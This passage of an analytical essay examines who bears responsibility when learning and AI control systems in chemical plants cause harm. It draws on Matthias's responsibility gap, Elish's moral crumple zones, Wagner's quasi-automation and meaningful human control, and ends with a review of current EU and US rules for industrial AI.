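Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she or he misses an important meeting. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the lift had since changed its own settings. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a mistake isn't evidence of a flaw. He lists the controlling computer of a nuclear power plant among the machines that people can't supervise in real time.

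The second premise applies less well to process plants than to lifts. The controller at Yokkaichi learned on a simulator before it moved a valve by itself, and engineers can freeze a program's rules after training. These steps reduce the problem, but a frozen rule can still be hard to predict.

The third premise is weaker because it assumes that an engineer who can't predict a particular move has no control over it. An engineer who can't say whether the AI will choose 3% or 5% can still make sure that it never chooses more than 10%. Matthias rejects statistical assurances because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well doesn't rule out a bad one. That objection doesn't apply to hard limits, which are common in plants.

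The usual reply to Matthias is that designers, employers and organisations remain answerable for building the machine, buying it, and choosing where and within what limits to run it. He anticipates this reply. In a footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point" and says there may have been no safe alternative to sell. In a plant there is nearly always a safe alternative. The company could have run the reactor's AI in advisory mode, given it a narrower range, or left the feed to the operators. Instead, people who could have known better chose to let it raise the feed while nobody measured the cooling.

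The reply doesn't cover every case. If the range was sensible, the tests were thorough and the operator was alert, but the AI still found a harmful combination of moves that nobody had imagined, then perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias's own account shows that such cases aren't new. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. Learning systems may well make such cases more common, which would be a good reason to settle in advance who pays and who has to fix the system.

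Companies can also create an avoidable responsibility gap, for instance by keeping no record of who widened the AI's range or why. Matthias seems to have moved toward this view. His 2004 argument was about what programmers can know, but in a 2023 interview with The Irish Times he complained about power, saying that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

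### The moral crumple zone

The opposite worry is that the nearest person will be blamed whether or not they had much control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's primary cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened, as it was meant to, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

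The operators faced a mass of alarms and had no direct reading of how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off pumps that had started automatically. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. An Associated Press story that summer opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed. Elish points out that such stories left management's decisions in the background. The filters had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also chosen a way of testing the valves that saved time and money.

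The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded, as newspapers had reported, that "inappropriate operator action" was the major factor that made the accident serious. But it explained the operators' actions by poor training, unclear procedures, a failure to learn from earlier incidents and the design of the control room. It attributed these problems to the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator, and was convinced that an accident like this one was eventually inevitable.

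According to the President's Commission, the control room at Three Mile Island seems to have been a compromise among the utility, its parent company, the architect-engineer and the reactor's supplier. The Commission also found that the regulator had no office that examined how people and machines worked together, and that it kept licensing plants with similarly deficient control rooms. The "operating personnel" whose mistakes the Commission criticised included engineers and supervisors. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inquiry commissioned a study of how far the control room, training and emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors.

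The early headlines fit the idea of a crumple zone very well, but the commission's report fits it only in part. Elish knows that the report stressed systemic problems, but she quotes its remark that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Readers could easily take that to mean the operators' failures, but the report was also so critical of managers and regulators that the phrase may include theirs.

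The operators' control was "limited" because they could neither see the water level nor understand what was happening, and so lacked two of the four conditions of operator control. They did have the authority to run the pumps and, for hours, the time to switch them back on. They decided to stop the pumps, but the two missing conditions made it much less fair to hold them accountable for that decision.

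Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. The technician could also tell that something was wrong only when patients reported pain. Elish's cases are a handful of famous accidents, mostly seen through American media, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

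She also describes how blame can be built into a system before any accident. Under the certification standards she cites, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. The same could happen on the reactor if the specification assumed that an operator can stop a temperature rise in ten minutes when it really takes twelve. Any operator who failed to stop it in time would then appear in the report as the cause.

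### Liability without control

Advisory mode may produce crumple zones more easily than closed-loop mode, because the log always ends with a person entering the setpoint. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's decision. One of his examples is police searches of air passengers flagged by an algorithm. An officer who isn't really free to ignore the algorithm is still personally liable for the search. Another example is the partly self-driving car, whose driver may need 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control.

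Companies can have a legal reason to keep people who approve automated decisions without reviewing them. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, and a company may try to avoid the restriction by having someone click to approve each decision. Article 22 wouldn't apply to a decision about a feed rate, but a plant could be tempted to do the same if "the operator approved it" were a better defence than "the AI did it".

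Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation: the person has little time, little training for the task, little support, incomplete information, no real authority to change the result, a need to adapt to a system that should serve them, or heavy liability if it fails. A plant could check its operators' jobs against this list in an afternoon. The reactor's operators are probably well trained but lack information, since nobody shows them the state of the jacket.

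Two of the signs need adjusting. Wagner thinks a person with real authority should overrule the machine regularly, but an operator who seldom refuses an AI that is seldom wrong may be doing the job well. The share of wrong recommendations the operator catches is a better sign. Heavy liability is suspicious only when the person lacks control, since surgeons carry plenty of liability and have plenty of control.

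Wagner proposes that people with little agency shouldn't carry much liability, and that courts and regulators should examine the technical system even when a person approved its output. His model is the "just culture" in EU aviation rules, under which front-line staff aren't punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts aren't tolerated. This would suit a plant, because its engineers can improve the AI only if operators admit when they have accepted bad advice. Wagner also says that technology is partly responsible for its decisions. That goes too far by Hubig's conditions, but the proposal doesn't depend on it.

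### Meaningful human control

Matthias and Wagner both make responsibility depend on control, so it would help to know what kind of control is enough. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
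- **Tracing.** The outcome can be traced back to at least one person, in the design or the use of the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires an operator to control the equipment directly. This makes the idea attractive for plants, where much of the equipment has to act without waiting for an operator's approval.

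The first case is the advised feed change. The people at the plant want more product, but not if it uses up their last cooling reserve. An AI that recommends 5% more feed with the valve at 95% doesn't track their reason for keeping that reserve, perhaps because no one put it into the objective. The operator can act on that reason by refusing the change. So the operator and the AI together may meet the tracking condition when the AI alone fails it, provided that the operator thinks about the cooling. Tracing leads to the operator only if they understood what they were accepting. If they couldn't have known about the fouling, tracing has to lead further back, to an engineer who knew that the AI didn't account for it.

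With the automatic change, nobody adds the missing reason at the last moment, so the AI must track it from the start, for example by measuring heat transfer and stopping when the reserve gets too small. Tracing must lead to the engineer who set the range or the manager who approved the system. If it leads only to people who never understood the system, the tracing condition fails, regardless of how many people signed off.

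A change that the AI makes automatically can therefore be under better human control than one it recommends to an operator. An arrangement in which the AI monitors the jacket and a competent engineer reviews its range every month meets both conditions better than one in which the AI ignores the jacket and an operator clicks to approve its recommendations. This contradicts the common assumption that more human approval always means more human control.

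The two conditions are abstract, and Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to turn them into something designers can use. He places control on a scale by how close people are to the system's operation, from the "proximal" control of a driver or operator to the "distal" control of designers, regulators and society. He then reviews related approaches to find requirements that would put tracking and tracing into practice. The table pairs some of these requirements with what they might mean on the reactor.

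| Requirement | On the reactor |
|---|---|
| Identifiable people with the knowledge and ability to act | A named engineer for the range and a named operator on each shift |
| Reviewers with the authority to alter a decision | The operator can cancel any move, and the engineer can take the AI out of service |
| Decisions that people can reproduce and trace | A log of the measurements, software version, objective and range behind every move |
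| A clear description of the conditions for which the system is designed | No feed increases once the cooling valve is more than 70% open |
| A second automated system that flags harmful decisions for human review | A separate program that estimates heat transfer from its own sensors |

He also describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini to write human control as if-then rules. The "if" part is what the system is doing, where and how, and the "then" part is what a person must do. A rule for the reactor might be that if the AI proposes raising the feed by more than 2% at night, the operator must approve it. It is easy to check afterwards whether this rule was followed, unlike a rule such as "the operator supervises the AI".

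Calvert presents the framework as suitable for any field. He built it from work on weapons, automated driving and health care, because these fields had developed the idea further than energy or manufacturing, so a process plant would be a new test. Cummings, a critic of the separate approaches, argues that human control isn't enough for weapons, because people make mistakes and machines do some tasks better, and that such systems need certification. The reactor's shutdown system supports her argument, since nobody wants a person to approve each shutdown. Calvert answers that certification fits within tracing, because somebody has to certify the systems.

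Tracing is easy to satisfy on paper by writing an engineer's name on a form, a weakness that matters more in a company. If that engineer can't order the jacket cleaned or get an extra sensor paid for, the company has only shifted the blame from the operators to an engineer who also lacks the power to fix the problem.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The main duty for a hazardous chemical plant in the EU is set out in the Seveso III Directive of 2012, which predates the AI rules. The directive requires the "operator", meaning the company that runs the site, to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. The company can't meet this duty by blaming its software or the person on shift.

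The EU's AI Act puts its strictest demands on "high-risk" systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system in a plant could be high-risk in two ways. Its use could be on the Act's list, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production. It could also be a safety component of a product, such as machinery or pressure equipment, that EU law requires an outside body to assess.

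The feed AI in the example reactor probably falls outside both. An AI that kept the pressure safe in a public gas network would be much more likely to count as high-risk. A program that scored the reactor's operators on how they handled its advice could also be high-risk, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover several of Wagner's seven signs. A plant whose AI is not classed as high-risk could still use both articles as a checklist, at little cost compared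 with the AI itself.

In the 2024 version of the EU AI Act, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Industry has also pressed for less overlap between the Act and machinery law. A company should therefore work from the latest consolidated version of the Act rather than older summaries.

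The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and of machinery that contains them. It also requires that people be able to correct such machinery at any time to keep it safe. These requirements would cover a learning shutdown device on a compressor, but not a feed optimiser that performs no safety function, even though the optimiser may determine how often the shutdown system has to act.

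The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 covers AI in industrial control much more directly, but it is not binding. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in a particular plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. It advises against leaving safety decisions to language models. A court or an inspector could perhaps use the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

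None of these rules determines who compensates the burned contractor. In 2019, Hubig discussed two ways to ensure that someone does. One was an idea from the European Parliament, an "electronic person" with a fund that injured people could sue. The other was to extend strict liability, which applies without fault, beyond the physical goods that German product liability law then covered.

EU law has taken something like the second path. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The contractor could claim against the AI's supplier by showing that the software was defective and caused the burn, without proving that anyone was careless. The directive doesn't cover property used only for business, so compensation for the damaged reactor would still depend on the company's insurance and its contract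 with the supplier.
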